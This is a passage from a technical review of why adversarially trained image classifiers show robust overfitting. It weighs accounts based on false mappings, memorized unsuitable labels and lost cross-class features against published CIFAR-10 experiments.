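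Their argument that smaller steps favour these features comes from *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (2019), which studied ordinary training and concluded that a low learning rate leads a network to memorize patterns that are hard to fit but easy to generalize. In one experiment, the researchers added a small patch to CIFAR-10 images. A network with a low initial rate memorized the patch immediately, while one with a high initial rate did so only after the rate was cut.

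The patch experiment supports the claim that step size affects which patterns a network learns. It supports this claim less clearly for false mappings, because a cat pattern is easy to generalize as a sign of "cat", but its link with "dog" holds only for perturbed training pictures.

### A formal definition

Wang and colleagues define a falsely memorized feature by comparing what a network can fit before and after the decay. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, let $t$ stand for the training configuration, including the learning rate. The features that the network can fit robustly on the training data are

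$$\mathcal{H}_t=\left\{f_\theta \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{train}}}\left[\inf_{\delta\in S} y\cdot f_\theta(x+\delta)\right]>0,\ \ \theta \text{ attainable under } t\right\}.$$

The first condition resembles the definition of a robustly useful feature, but it applies only to the training images. The second is that training under configuration $t$ can produce the feature. A non-robust feature $f$ is falsely memorized if

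$$f\notin\mathcal{H}_{\text{before}}\quad\text{and}\quad f\in\mathcal{H}_{\text{after}}.$$

After the decay, such a feature withstands attacks on the training images, but attacks on new images can still reverse it. It appears robust during training only because training uses no new images.

The definition does not mention features of another class. An overfitted network's output could meet it, if that output is right for attacked training images and wrong for most attacked test images. A network could produce such output by memorizing peculiarities of individual pictures, without learning anything about cat patterns on dogs. The definition therefore describes robustness that exists only on the training set, and evidence for false mappings has to come from experiments.

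### The alternative of plain memorization

A simpler explanation is that the network memorizes details of hard training images, which makes its answers on new images easier to change, whatever the perturbations contain. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* models this kind of memorization mathematically. Each training image in the model has one patch with a class signal and several patches of random noise. In a few images, the small network cannot represent the signal.

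If a teacher network gives confident labels to images whose signal the student can't detect, the student can only fit them by memorizing their noise. The paper proves that this memorized noise eventually overpowers the signal the student had learned from other images. The training attack changes only the signal patch, which the student can't detect in the images it memorizes, so target-class features play no part in the loss of robustness. The model is very simple, but it shows that a network can lose robustness while fitting its training set without learning false mappings.

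Wang and colleagues run most of their experiments on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, and the usual ten-step training attack at ε = 8/255. The learning rate follows the standard schedule of Rice and colleagues, dropping from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150, but training can continue to epoch 1,000. A comparison run keeps the rate at 0.1 throughout. By epoch 1,000, the network trained with the decaying rate had a robust accuracy of 94.67 per cent on its training images.

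### Larger cuts and stronger overfitting

If learning rate decay causes overfitting by strengthening the trainer, a larger decay should cause more overfitting. Wang and colleagues divided the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 (no decay) to 20, and overfitting increased steadily with the factor.

The table shows robust test accuracy, in per cent, under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The figures come from a related set of runs in which the researchers evaluated a moving average of the network's parameters instead of the latest ones.

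| Learning rate divided by | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 56.43 | 56.23 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 56.21 | 55.95 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 55.98 | 50.87 | 5.11 |
| 10 | 55.05 | 47.60 | 7.45 |

Most of the growth in the gap in these runs comes from a worse final checkpoint. Without averaging, a larger cut in the learning rate can also widen the gap by improving the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues found that the lowest robust error was 49.3 per cent when they cut the rate from 0.1 to 0.05, 46.7 per cent for a cut to 0.01, and 46.0 per cent for a cut to 0.006. The gap is therefore not a pure measure of how much false information a network has learned.

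Wang and colleagues repeated the cosine and linear learning rate schedules of Rice and colleagues and again saw severe overfitting after epoch 130 of 200. By that point, the cosine schedule had lowered the learning rate to about 0.027, roughly a quarter of its initial value, and the linear schedule had lowered it to about 0.046, roughly half.

Larger networks, which can fit more, also tended to lose more robustness. With the same basic recipe, robust accuracy fell between the best and final checkpoints by 0.89 percentage points for the small MobileNetV2, 6.31 points for PreActResNet-18 and 8.08 points for the much larger WideResNet-34-10.

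Plain memorization would also explain all of this, since smaller steps and larger networks make it easier to memorize anything. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) found that in ordinary training on a dataset with 10 per cent noise, a large initial learning rate suppressed memorization of the noisy data, while a small constant rate did not. That experiment used no adversarial perturbations, so no attack could have added target-class features.

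The timing does not even require an account of what the network memorizes. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, derived an upper bound on the adversarial loss for new data that contains the term

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma).$$

$H$ measures how sharply the adversarial training loss curves when the parameters change, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the parameters fluctuate because training batches are chosen at random. A cut in the learning rate quickly reduces the fluctuations along the sharpest directions, which lowers the term. Further training keeps increasing the curvature, and the term eventually rises again.

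This explanation matches both the brief improvement in robust test accuracy after the cut and the long decline, while false mappings explain only the decline. But Xu and Zhang derive only an upper bound on the loss, so a rise in that bound does not prove that curvature reduces robustness. False mappings might also contribute to the increase in curvature. The decay experiments show that a strong trainer matters but do not identify what it learns.

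### Attack strength

Wang and colleagues varied the attacker's ε from 0, which is ordinary training, to 20/255, and increased the number of PGD steps to as many as 25. Overfitting became worse up to about ε = 10/255 and then declined. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports the same increase in overfitting with ε on CIFAR-10 at 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, with relatively mild overfitting at 2/255.

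The balance account explains why overfitting is worst at intermediate attack strengths. A weak attack adds few non-robust features, so the trainer learns few false mappings. A very strong attack adds so many that the trainer can't fit them even after the learning rate decay. In between, the perturbations contain a lot of false information and the trainer can still learn it.

Plain memorization predicts a similar curve. Under a weak attack, most training pictures are easy, and the network has little need to memorize their peculiarities. As ε grows, more pictures become hard enough to require memorization. Under a very strong attack, the network can no longer memorize most of them. The fall beyond 10/255 is evidence against the idea that stronger attacks always make overfitting worse, but it does not distinguish between the two explanations.

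Wang and colleagues also strengthened the training attack only after the decay, while still testing at 8/255. They again averaged the parameters over training. Robust accuracy fell from the best to the final checkpoint by 7.45 percentage points with a training ε of 8/255, 6.00 points at 10/255, 3.96 at 12/255 and 0.82 at 16/255.

This confirms that a stronger attacker can offset a stronger trainer. But the best checkpoint's clean accuracy dropped from 83.50 per cent at 8/255 to 69.51 per cent at 16/255, so the network probably fitted both true and false features less.

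Wang and colleagues varied the features more directly by adding non-robust features to the training images. They later used the idea of balance to design a training method.

### Relearning early adversarial examples

More specifically, the account predicts that the network will fail to learn the perturbations that defeat it while the learning rate is high, but will learn them after the rate drops. To test this, Wang and colleagues attacked the training images at epoch 60 and stored the examples that the network misclassified. They then gave these examples to checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards and counted how often they predicted the original, correct label. The attack used 20 steps and ε = 16/255, twice the usual limit.

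The later checkpoints classified most of the old examples correctly with learning-rate decay, but fewer than 25 per cent without it. The run without decay had just as many epochs to learn from similar perturbations, so the difference comes from the learning rate rather than the length of training.

The test shows that the network can overcome the old perturbations, but not how. After the decay, the network resists most attacks on its training images, so perturbations made for a much earlier checkpoint should rarely fool it. A network that had memorized the dog's original picture well enough to classify it correctly despite the perturbation would pass the test without having to link the cat pattern with "dog".

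The results on test images fit plain memorization better, because the new ability on training images did not carry over to them. If the network had learned in general that a certain cat pattern means "dog", it should also have become better at recognizing test dogs that have the pattern. In the made-up example, the network would misclassify a new dog with $v=-1$ and $g=2$ before the decay and classify it correctly afterward.

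Wang and colleagues take the lack of improvement as a sign that the network memorized features that do not generalize. That makes sense for a false mapping, which does not help the network recognize clean images. But their account also requires the mapping to affect new cats, or an attacker could not exploit it. A link that works on new cats but not on new dogs would have to depend on the visible animal in a way they do not explain. A small part of what the network memorizes may instead generalize, enough to help attackers who search for it but too little to help with old perturbations.

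A more direct test would take the cat patterns that the attack added to training images of dogs at epoch 60 and add them to test images of cats. If the account is right, an overfitted network should misclassify these cats as dogs more often than an earlier checkpoint does. Memorization alone gives no reason to expect that mistake.

The relearning test also assumes that the old perturbations contain target-class features. To check this, Wang and colleagues relabelled the misclassified examples from epoch 60 with the classes the network had assigned them. Starting from the same checkpoint, they then used ordinary training on these wrong labels. Clean test accuracy settled above 55 per cent, whereas with random labels it quickly fell to about 10 per cent.

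This is weaker evidence than the original relabelling experiments, in which a new network had to learn everything from the perturbed images. The checkpoint in this test could already classify clean images, and it already gave the perturbed ones their new labels. Fitting those labels therefore required little change, whereas random labels conflicted with much of what the network had learned. Some of the 55 per cent may come from its earlier training rather than from the perturbed images. Training a new network on the same examples would remove this doubt.

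### Errors between pairs of classes

The account predicts that the test errors that become more common should be the reverse of earlier training errors. If attacks made the network classify many training images of dogs as cats before the learning rate decay, the network should later associate cat patterns with the label "dog". Attacks should then make it classify more test images of cats as dogs.

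To test this, Wang and colleagues recorded how often attacked images of each class $i$ ended up in each class $j$. They compared the training errors before the decay with the change in the reverse test errors,

$$P^{\text{train, before}}_{ij}\quad\text{and}\quad P^{\text{test, after}}_{ji}-P^{\text{test, before}}_{ji},$$

and calculated the correlation over all pairs of classes. The correlation grew steadily after the decay and stayed close to zero without it. The cosine and linear schedules gave the same pattern.

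Similarity between classes could produce some of this correlation without any false mapping. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) examined adversarially trained networks on six image datasets. The networks easily confused similar classes in both directions, such as cats and dogs on CIFAR-10 or the digits 6 and 8 on SVHN, but rarely confused dissimilar classes such as dogs and trucks. If memorization made a network generally less robust, new errors would probably appear between classes that were already easy to confuse. Training errors from dog to cat would then correlate with new test errors from cat to dog because the two animals look alike.

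Wang and colleagues report only the correlation between errors in opposite directions. The correlation between errors in the same direction would help distinguish false mappings from class similarity. If similarity were the whole explanation, training errors from dog to cat should predict new test errors from dog to cat about as well as new test errors from cat to dog. False mappings should make the correlation with cat-to-dog errors stronger.

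Their results on the symmetry of the errors partly fill this gap. A confusion matrix $A$ counts how many test images of each class the model assigns to each other class under attack. If the errors between every pair of classes are equally common in both directions, $A$ equals its transpose $A^\top$. Wang and colleagues measured the difference by the spectral norm of $A-A^\top$, which was at least 350 before epoch 100 and at most 150 after epoch 200. Without decay, the matrix stayed much less symmetric. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, and the norm would be 350 if the errors between one pair of classes differed by 350 images between the two directions and all other pairs were balanced.

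Similarity between classes doesn't alone explain why the matrix becomes more symmetric. Suppose attacks turn 300 dogs into "cats" and 100 cats into "dogs". If both numbers rise by 80, the difference is still 200. The matrix becomes more symmetric only if the rarer error grows more than the common one, or the common one declines. False mappings from dog to cat during training would make the rarer error grow more, because they make cats easier to turn into "dogs".

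But the decay may also have removed a bias towards or against some classes that comes with large training steps. Suppose the network favors "cat" at a learning rate of 0.1, so it often mistakes dogs for cats but rarely mistakes cats for dogs. If smaller steps remove that bias, it will mistake fewer dogs for cats and more cats for dogs. This would make the matrix more symmetric and produce the reverse correlation, without the network learning anything false about cat patterns.

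There are signs of such a bias. Wang and colleagues attribute the lopsided errors before the learning-rate decay to the dataset itself and call class 6, frogs, intrinsically vulnerable. But in Tian and colleagues' comparable network, robust accuracy was 57.4 per cent for frogs, compared with 52.1 per cent overall and 25.3 per cent for cats, the most vulnerable class. The frogs' vulnerability may therefore come from the particular training run or learning rate rather than from CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues also describe the matrix as becoming symmetric immediately after the decay, whereas robust overfitting develops over many epochs.

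The correlation, by contrast, keeps growing as training continues, which a one-off loss of bias would not explain. This is the best evidence for false mappings in these experiments. One could separate the two effects by using the best checkpoint as the baseline instead of one from before the learning rate decay. The best checkpoint has already trained at the lower rate, so a later rise in the reverse errors could not come from the decay itself. If that rise still followed the earlier training errors, and did so more closely than errors in the same direction did, it would be hard to explain by memorization alone.

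## Robust overfitting as memorization of unsuitable labels

Plain memorization could explain much of the evidence for false mappings, but not why memorizing attacked images does harm. In 2021, two groups of researchers proposed that the labels are at fault. Adversarial training gives every altered image a one-hot label, which puts all the probability on the original class, even if the alteration has made the image ambiguous. A network that fits these labels learns to make confident predictions on ambiguous images. This could damage its robustness even if the perturbations contained no features of the target class.

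### Fitting random labels

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether networks can memorize adversarial examples. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a large WideResNet at ε = 8/255. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the network can fit them only by memorizing each image and predicting the same label for every allowed perturbation of it.

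Standard adversarial training failed to fit the random labels. A variant called TRADES succeeded. It minimizes

$$\sum_i\left[L(\theta, x_i, y_i)+\beta\max_{x_i'} D\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\Vert\, f_\theta(x_i')\big)\right],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the network's output probabilities, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ was 6. In TRADES, the label applies only to the clean image $x_i$. The altered image $x_i'$ has to produce the same output as the clean one, whatever that output is. Without regularization, the network gave the assigned random label to 99.55 per cent of the attacked training images.

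The standard method therefore doesn't fail for lack of capacity. Larger networks, other optimizers and a weaker attack did not help. The standard method could fit random labels at ε = 1/255 but not at 2/255.

Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients. Let $J$ be the loss under the worst perturbation, and suppose that perturbing an image by a distance $r$ changes the gradient of the ordinary loss $L$ by at most $Kr$. Then, for two parameter settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

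$$\lVert\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\rVert \le \lVert\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\rVert + 2\varepsilon K.$$

If the two settings are close, the first term on the right is small, but the second stays the same size. A tiny update can change which perturbation is worst, which can make the gradient jump. The bound allows such jumps but doesn't show that they happen. The researchers did observe them in standard adversarial training, while the gradients of TRADES changed smoothly. When they started with the ordinary loss on clean images and gradually replaced it with the adversarial loss, the standard method also learned the random labels.

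Networks can therefore memorize attacked images under arbitrary labels. This doesn't show that they also memorize them when the labels are correct, but the learning curves hint that they do. When only some labels were random, test accuracy peaked before the network fitted the wrong labels, then declined. Robust test accuracy also peaked and then declined when no labels were random.

### Labels that demand too much confidence

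Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute this decline to the one-hot labels. Some images already lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack can move them closer still. If a picture of a dog looks somewhat like a cat, its worst allowed version might deserve a label of 60 per cent "dog", but the training label is still 100 per cent. After enough training, the network memorizes these hard images with their overconfident labels, and its robustness on new images falls. This can happen even if the dataset's labels are correct, because a label that is right for the clean image can be too confident for its perturbed versions.

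One of their two pieces of evidence is that robust overfitting did not occur when they repeated adversarial training with small values of ε, using either the standard method or TRADES. One would expect this if one-hot labels suit a small neighbourhood of an image better than a large one. But the result doesn't favour this account over false mappings, since a weak attack also adds few features of another class.

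The other evidence is that the same images tend to be hard for different networks. Dong, Xu and colleagues trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked all the training images by their adversarial loss in each. Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85. If there are no ties, 92.5 per cent of image pairs were in the same order in both rankings. For two different architectures, a WideResNet and a ResNet-18, the coefficient was 0.78, or 89 per cent of pairs.

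So an image's difficulty depends mostly on the dataset and much less on the training run. But a hard image can still have a suitable label. For example, it could clearly show a rare kind of dog that the network hasn't seen often enough to recognize. The highest-loss images that the researchers display are hard for people to recognize too, and the researchers note that some of the labels may be wrong. Ordinary labelling mistakes could therefore account for part of the effect.

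If comparing altered images with one-hot labels causes robust overfitting, TRADES should overfit less, because it never makes that comparison directly. Wang and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.93 percentage points between the best and final checkpoints, less than half the fall under standard adversarial training. With the larger WideResNet-34-10, it fell by 8.64 points, slightly more than under the standard method. A large network can fit the one-hot labels on clean images almost perfectly, and TRADES then trains it to make the same confident predictions on the altered images. These mixed results are compatible with the memorization account but support it only weakly.

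### Implicit label noise

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, made the idea of an unsuitable label more precise. They treat the true label $y$ of an ambiguous image $x$ as a random draw from its class probabilities $P(Y\mid x)$. The label noise in a training set $\mathcal D$ of $N$ images is the share whose assigned label $\tilde y$ differs from the true one:

$$p_e(\mathcal D)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1(\tilde y_i\ne y_i).$$

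An attack changes an image's true class probabilities, but adversarial training keeps the original label. The altered training set therefore contains label noise even if every clean label was right. Apart from sampling error, the share of noisy labels is at least as large as the average total variation distance between the assigned and the true class probabilities. For two classes, this distance is the difference in the probability of either one.

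A made-up example with two overlapping classes shows the size of the effect. Suppose a single measurement $x$ distinguishes cats from dogs imperfectly. It follows a normal distribution with mean −1 for dogs and 1 for cats, with standard deviation 1 for both, and the two animals are equally common. An image with measurement $x$ then shows a dog with probability

$$P(\text{dog}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{2x}}.$$

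An attacker who can shift $x$ by 0.5 moves a dog from −1 to −0.5, which lowers this probability from 88.1 to 73.1 per cent. The label stays the same, so the mismatch is 15 percentage points. The same shift lowers the probability only from 99.75 to 99.33 per cent for a dog at −3, but from 50 to 26.9 per cent for a dog at 0, so most of the noise comes from pictures that were already ambiguous.

The mismatch also produces contradictory labels. In the altered training set, the images at −0.5 are dogs that started at −1 and cats that started at 0. About 62 per cent of them are labelled "dog", whereas 73 per cent of natural images at that point show dogs. The measurement is now a weaker guide to the label, and a network can fit every label only by memorizing other details of each picture.

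Small shifts can add up to a lot of label noise because they affect every image. Dong, Liu and Shang consider a set of identical images that are certain to show one class. If an attack lowers that certainty to 90 per cent, about 10 per cent of the labels count as wrong, although the assigned label is still by far the most likely for each image.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound for the altered set $\mathcal D'$. It assumes a single-step attacker who knows the true class probabilities. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

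$$p_e(\mathcal D')\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_m\,\big(1-q(\mathcal D)\big)}{2L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma_M}{4}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $q(\mathcal D)$ is the data quality, the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images. $L$ limits how fast the label's true probability can change with the image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability around an image. For small ε, the guaranteed noise grows with ε and is larger for ambiguous data.

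The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet with photographs because $\sigma_m$ must be positive, which means the true probability has to curve upwards in every direction around an image. Many combinations of pixel changes probably don't affect whether a picture shows a dog, so the curvature in those directions is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. A second theorem replaces the ideal attacker with one who uses a trained network, but it requires the network's probabilities to be close to the true ones. Dong, Liu and Shang concede that this approximation may be poor unless training regularizes the network carefully. If an attack exploits an adversarial bug instead, it changes the network's output without changing the true probabilities, so no label noise arises.

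The experiments support the account better than the theorems do. Dong, Liu and Shang perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on this fixed set with standard training. At ε = 16/255 it clearly overfitted, whereas a network trained on the clean images did not. Random Gaussian noise did not cause overfitting even at 80/255, a strength chosen to make the task about as hard as the adversarial perturbations did. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the overfitting. But target-class features would also explain the difference, because Gaussian noise adds no features of any class. This experiment thus can't distinguish between label noise and false mappings.

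In adversarial training, overfitting depended on ε and data quality much as the theorem suggests. To vary quality, the researchers ranked the training images by the probability that an ensemble of adversarially trained networks assigned to their labels, and kept the highest-ranked ones. Robust overfitting diminished when networks were trained on these clearer images, and also when ε was small. However, attacks often fail on images that the ensemble's networks classify confidently, so training on these images would also give a network fewer false mappings to learn.

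Dong, Liu and Shang also tested whether adversarial training shows epoch-wise double descent, as research on noisy labels would predict. In this pattern, which can occur in ordinary training with many wrong labels, test error falls, rises and then falls again. They trained a fairly large WideResNet adversarially for much longer than usual, and its robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network showed only the fall and rise, while a small one kept improving. Network size has the same effect in ordinary training with noisy labels.

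Dong, Liu and Shang kept the learning rate at 0.1 in these runs, and robust overfitting still occurred. Wang and colleagues saw none at the same constant rate. Dong, Liu and Shang used a different network and no weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. Cutting the learning rate may be one way to give a network enough freedom to memorize, but robust overfitting can occur without it.

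### Label noise that leaves clean accuracy intact

If unsuitable labels cause robust overfitting, they must reduce robustness without reducing clean accuracy much, as happens in adversarial training. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues) showed that ordinary label noise can do this. The researchers took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, made 4,000 noisy copies of them and flipped some of the labels. As with Nakkiran's black and white squares, the network needed pixel noise to memorize the wrong labels. With very little pixel noise, it could not fit them and stayed robust. With somewhat more pixel noise, clean test error stayed close to zero over a range of label-noise rates, while error under attack rose sharply.

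The effect was even clearer on full image datasets. The conference version of *How benign is benign overfitting?* repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with three architectures. As the share of random labels increased, error under attack rose sharply, while clean error grew much more slowly.

The two-digit task also shows that the vulnerability comes from fitting wrong labels. In the network's internal representation, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images. For example, a 0 that an attack made the network classify as "1" lay near training images of 0 labelled "1". The network took longest to learn these wrong labels. By iteration 20 it separated the two digits well and had few adversarial examples, but by iteration 160 it had fitted all the wrong labels and had many. Stopping early avoids this increase, just as it avoids most of the loss of robustness in robust overfitting.

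But the same work also poses a problem for the memorization account, since adversarial training seems to resist noisy labels. When the researchers gave 15 per cent of the MNIST images random labels, an ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained one failed to fit the labels of 997 training images, 994 of them randomly labelled. Adversarially trained networks also did not fit the labelling mistakes that the researchers had found by hand in MNIST and CIFAR-10, or some unusual images that were correctly labelled.

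Adversarial training's resistance to wrong labels is weaker than it looks. If the experiment used all 60,000 MNIST training images, 15 per cent of them, or 9,000, received random labels. About 8,100 of those labels would have been wrong, since one random draw in ten gives the right digit, and the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly seven in eight of the wrong ones. The resistance can also wear off. Dong, Xu and colleagues' networks reached almost 100 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images, so they left hardly any images unfitted, whether mislabelled or unusual. Adversarial training may therefore delay the memorization of difficult labels without preventing it, which would be consistent with the late onset of robust overfitting.

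### Why ordinary training seldom overfits this way

Wang and colleagues object that memorization and double descent also occur in ordinary training, so neither can explain why adversarial training overfits when ordinary training hardly does. Ordinary training uses one-hot labels too, even for mislabelled and ambiguous images.

On the implicit-noise account, ordinary training overfits less than adversarial training because CIFAR-10 contains few wrong labels and ordinary training adds none, whereas adversarial training makes every label a little less suitable. Ordinary training should then overfit too if someone adds enough label noise. *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022) reports such a case on CIFAR-10. With 20 per cent random labels, test error clearly fell, rose and fell again early in training. The rise was much fainter with the original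 labels.

The objection also compares different measures, because people usually judge ordinary training by clean accuracy and adversarial training by robust accuracy. In both kinds of training, memorized noise harms robustness much more than clean accuracy. When Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network overfitted, its clean error even fell slightly, so that run would also have counted as benign if judged by clean accuracy alone.

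Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, question whether ordinary and adversarial training differ so much. In ordinary training, the share of training images that the network fitted with high confidence suddenly rose by 20 per cent around the first cut in the learning rate, and a gap of about 5 percentage points opened between training and test accuracy. Adversarial training showed a similar surge, and the network also became confident about the clean versions of the same images, although it had trained only on altered ones.

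In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed from 4.84 to 4.42 points when Lin and colleagues stopped training on images that the network had only just begun to fit with high confidence. The gap widened to 5.57 points when they instead removed images that the network had already fitted confidently before the learning rate dropped. The direction of these changes fits harmful memorization, but the changes are small. The gap is also weaker evidence than a fall in test accuracy, which defines robust overfitting. Networks seem to memorize images after the learning rate drops in both ordinary and adversarial training, but something about adversarial training makes the consequences far worse.

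In the implicit-noise account, the perturbation contributes to robust overfitting by making the labels unsuitable. Wang and colleagues also give the perturbation this role, so their objection applies more strongly to the general idea that networks memorize labels than to this version of it.

### Unsuitable labels and false mappings

The two accounts also describe the attack in similar terms. An attack moves a picture of a dog towards "cat" while the label stays "dog", and training the network to fit that label does harm. Wang and colleagues say that soft labels help because they prevent the network from learning a false mapping. Dong, Liu and Shang cite Ilyas and colleagues for the claim that perturbations distort the meaning of an image. When they needed a dataset with known class probabilities, they blended each CIFAR-10 image with one from another class and kept the first image's label.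 They described this as perturbing an image with features from other classes. It produces the same kind of mismatch between image and label that, in Wang and colleagues' account, teaches the network a false mapping.

How far the premises coincide depends on what counts as the true label of a perturbed image. Such images don't occur naturally, so the true label can't be determined by counting how many of them show cats. If it depends on human judgement, most labels remain correct at ε = 8/255, because people still classify about 90 per cent of attacked images correctly. There is then much less label noise than the account requires. If the true label instead depends on every pattern that predicts the class in photographs, including patterns people overlook, then adding cat features to an image of a dog makes the label "dog" less suitable by definition, and a target-class feature under the old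 label is label noise.

Unsuitable labels are the broader explanation for robust overfitting, and false mappings are one way they could arise and do harm. An attack could also weaken the dog features in a picture without adding any cat features. The label "dog" would then be too confident, but there would be no cat pattern for the model to link with it. In Dong, Xu and colleagues' version of the explanation, the picture may have been hard to classify from the start.

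The reverse errors that Wang and colleagues found could come from either a false mapping or memorized labels. If attacks push many training dogs into the region of cats and the network memorizes them there as "dog", an attacker can get a new cat classified as "dog" by moving it towards one of these memorized pictures, much as adversarial examples gathered around the mislabelled digits. Cat-to-dog errors would then increase even if the network had learned nothing general about cat patterns. However, a false mapping lets the attacker strengthen a cat pattern in many different pictures, whereas a memorized label only affects images that resemble a particular training example.

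A test in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* raises a problem for both. The researchers divided the training images into those their network could learn and those it could only memorize, then shuffled the labels of the second group. The network still reached nearly 100 per cent robust training accuracy on the shuffled images, and robust test accuracy declined just as it had with the correct labels. If the decline depended on how unsuitable the labels were, shuffling should have made it worse, because a dog labelled "truck" has a far less suitable label than an ambiguous dog labelled "dog". The result suggests that being forced to memorize an image causes the decline, whatever the label. Soft labels could still help in that case, because they reduce the pressure to memorize.

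False mappings could still form with shuffled labels, since an attack on a dog labelled "truck" would still add features of some other class. But the network would link those features with random labels, so the new test errors should no longer match the confusions between classes in normal training. Counting the errors for each pair of classes in such a run would show whether the false mappings that Wang and colleagues describe contribute to the decline or only accompany it.

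## Robust overfitting as a loss of features that generalize

When a network fits difficult training images late in adversarial training, it might rely less on the useful features it has already learned, or it might keep them and also memorize details that an attacker can exploit. Either change could lower robust test accuracy while leaving clean accuracy about the same.

### Features that several classes share

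In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang argue that the network loses useful features. They distinguish class-specific features, which belong to one class, from cross-class features, which several classes share. Wheels are a cross-class feature in CIFAR-10 because both cars and trucks have them.

Wheels help a network recognize a car under attack because they are evidence against the eight classes without wheels. To make the network answer "frog", an attacker has to overcome the wheels as well as the features specific to cars. But wheels also raise the score for "truck", and the one-hot label "car" gives "truck" a probability of zero. Early in training, when the loss is high, using wheels still lowers it. Later, according to Wei and colleagues, the network can reduce the loss further only by relying less on wheels and more on class-specific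 features, such as the curve of a car's roof. It also memorizes the training images, so robust training accuracy keeps rising. Robust test accuracy falls because the network now lacks evidence that it needs on new images.

### The Class Attribution Similarity score

A classifier's last layer computes the score for class $i$ as a weighted sum of features:

$$f(x)_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n} g(x)_j\,W[i,j].$$

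Here $g(x)_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the image $x$, and $W[i,j]$ is the weight of that feature for class $i$. The attribution vector lists the separate terms of the sum:

$$A_i(x)=\big(g(x)_1W[i,1],\;\dots,\;g(x)_nW[i,n]\big).$$

Wei and colleagues attack the test images, compute each image's vector for its correct class and average the vectors within each class. The class correlation matrix contains the cosine similarity between the averages for each pair of classes, and the Class Attribution Similarity score, or CAS, adds up its positive entries outside the diagonal:

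$$C[i,j]=\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\lVert A_i\rVert_2\,\lVert A_j\rVert_2},\qquad \text{CAS}=\sum_{i\ne j}\max\big(C[i,j],\,0\big).$$

With ten classes there are 90 such entries, so CAS can range from 0 to 90.

In a made-up example with three features (wheels, a car roof and a cargo bed), the average attribution vector is $(a,1,0)$ for cars and $(a,0,1)$ for trucks, where $a$ is the contribution of wheels. Their cosine similarity is $a^2/(a^2+1)$. It is 0.5 if wheels count as much as the roof or cargo bed, 0.2 if they count half as much, and zero if the network ignores them.

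Wei and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108. By epoch 70, several pairs of classes had clearly similar attribution vectors. These vectors overlapped more at epoch 108, but much of the overlap had disappeared by epoch 200. The table gives CAS and robust test accuracy (%) for this training ε and two larger ones.

| Training ε | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, final | Accuracy, epoch 10 | Accuracy, best | Accuracy, final |
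|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

At ε = 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, CAS hardly differed between the best and final checkpoints. The difference grew as ε rose to 8/255. At still larger values, CAS and robust accuracy both fell less between checkpoints. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a lower peak, because a very strong attack keeps the network from learning many shared features, so it has fewer to lose.

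CAS also fell on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under ℓ2 attacks, and in a vision transformer. It changed little with distillation, which trains a network on soft labels taken from another network's output probabilities. A soft label can give a picture of a car some probability of being a truck, so training does less to suppress features that cars and trucks share, such as wheels.

### How far the correlation goes

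CAS alone doesn't determine robustness. In all three runs, the network had a much lower CAS at the end of training than at epoch 10, but was 4 to 6 percentage points more robust. It had presumably learned other useful features. Losing shared features could still explain why robustness fell from its peak, but the table doesn't establish this.

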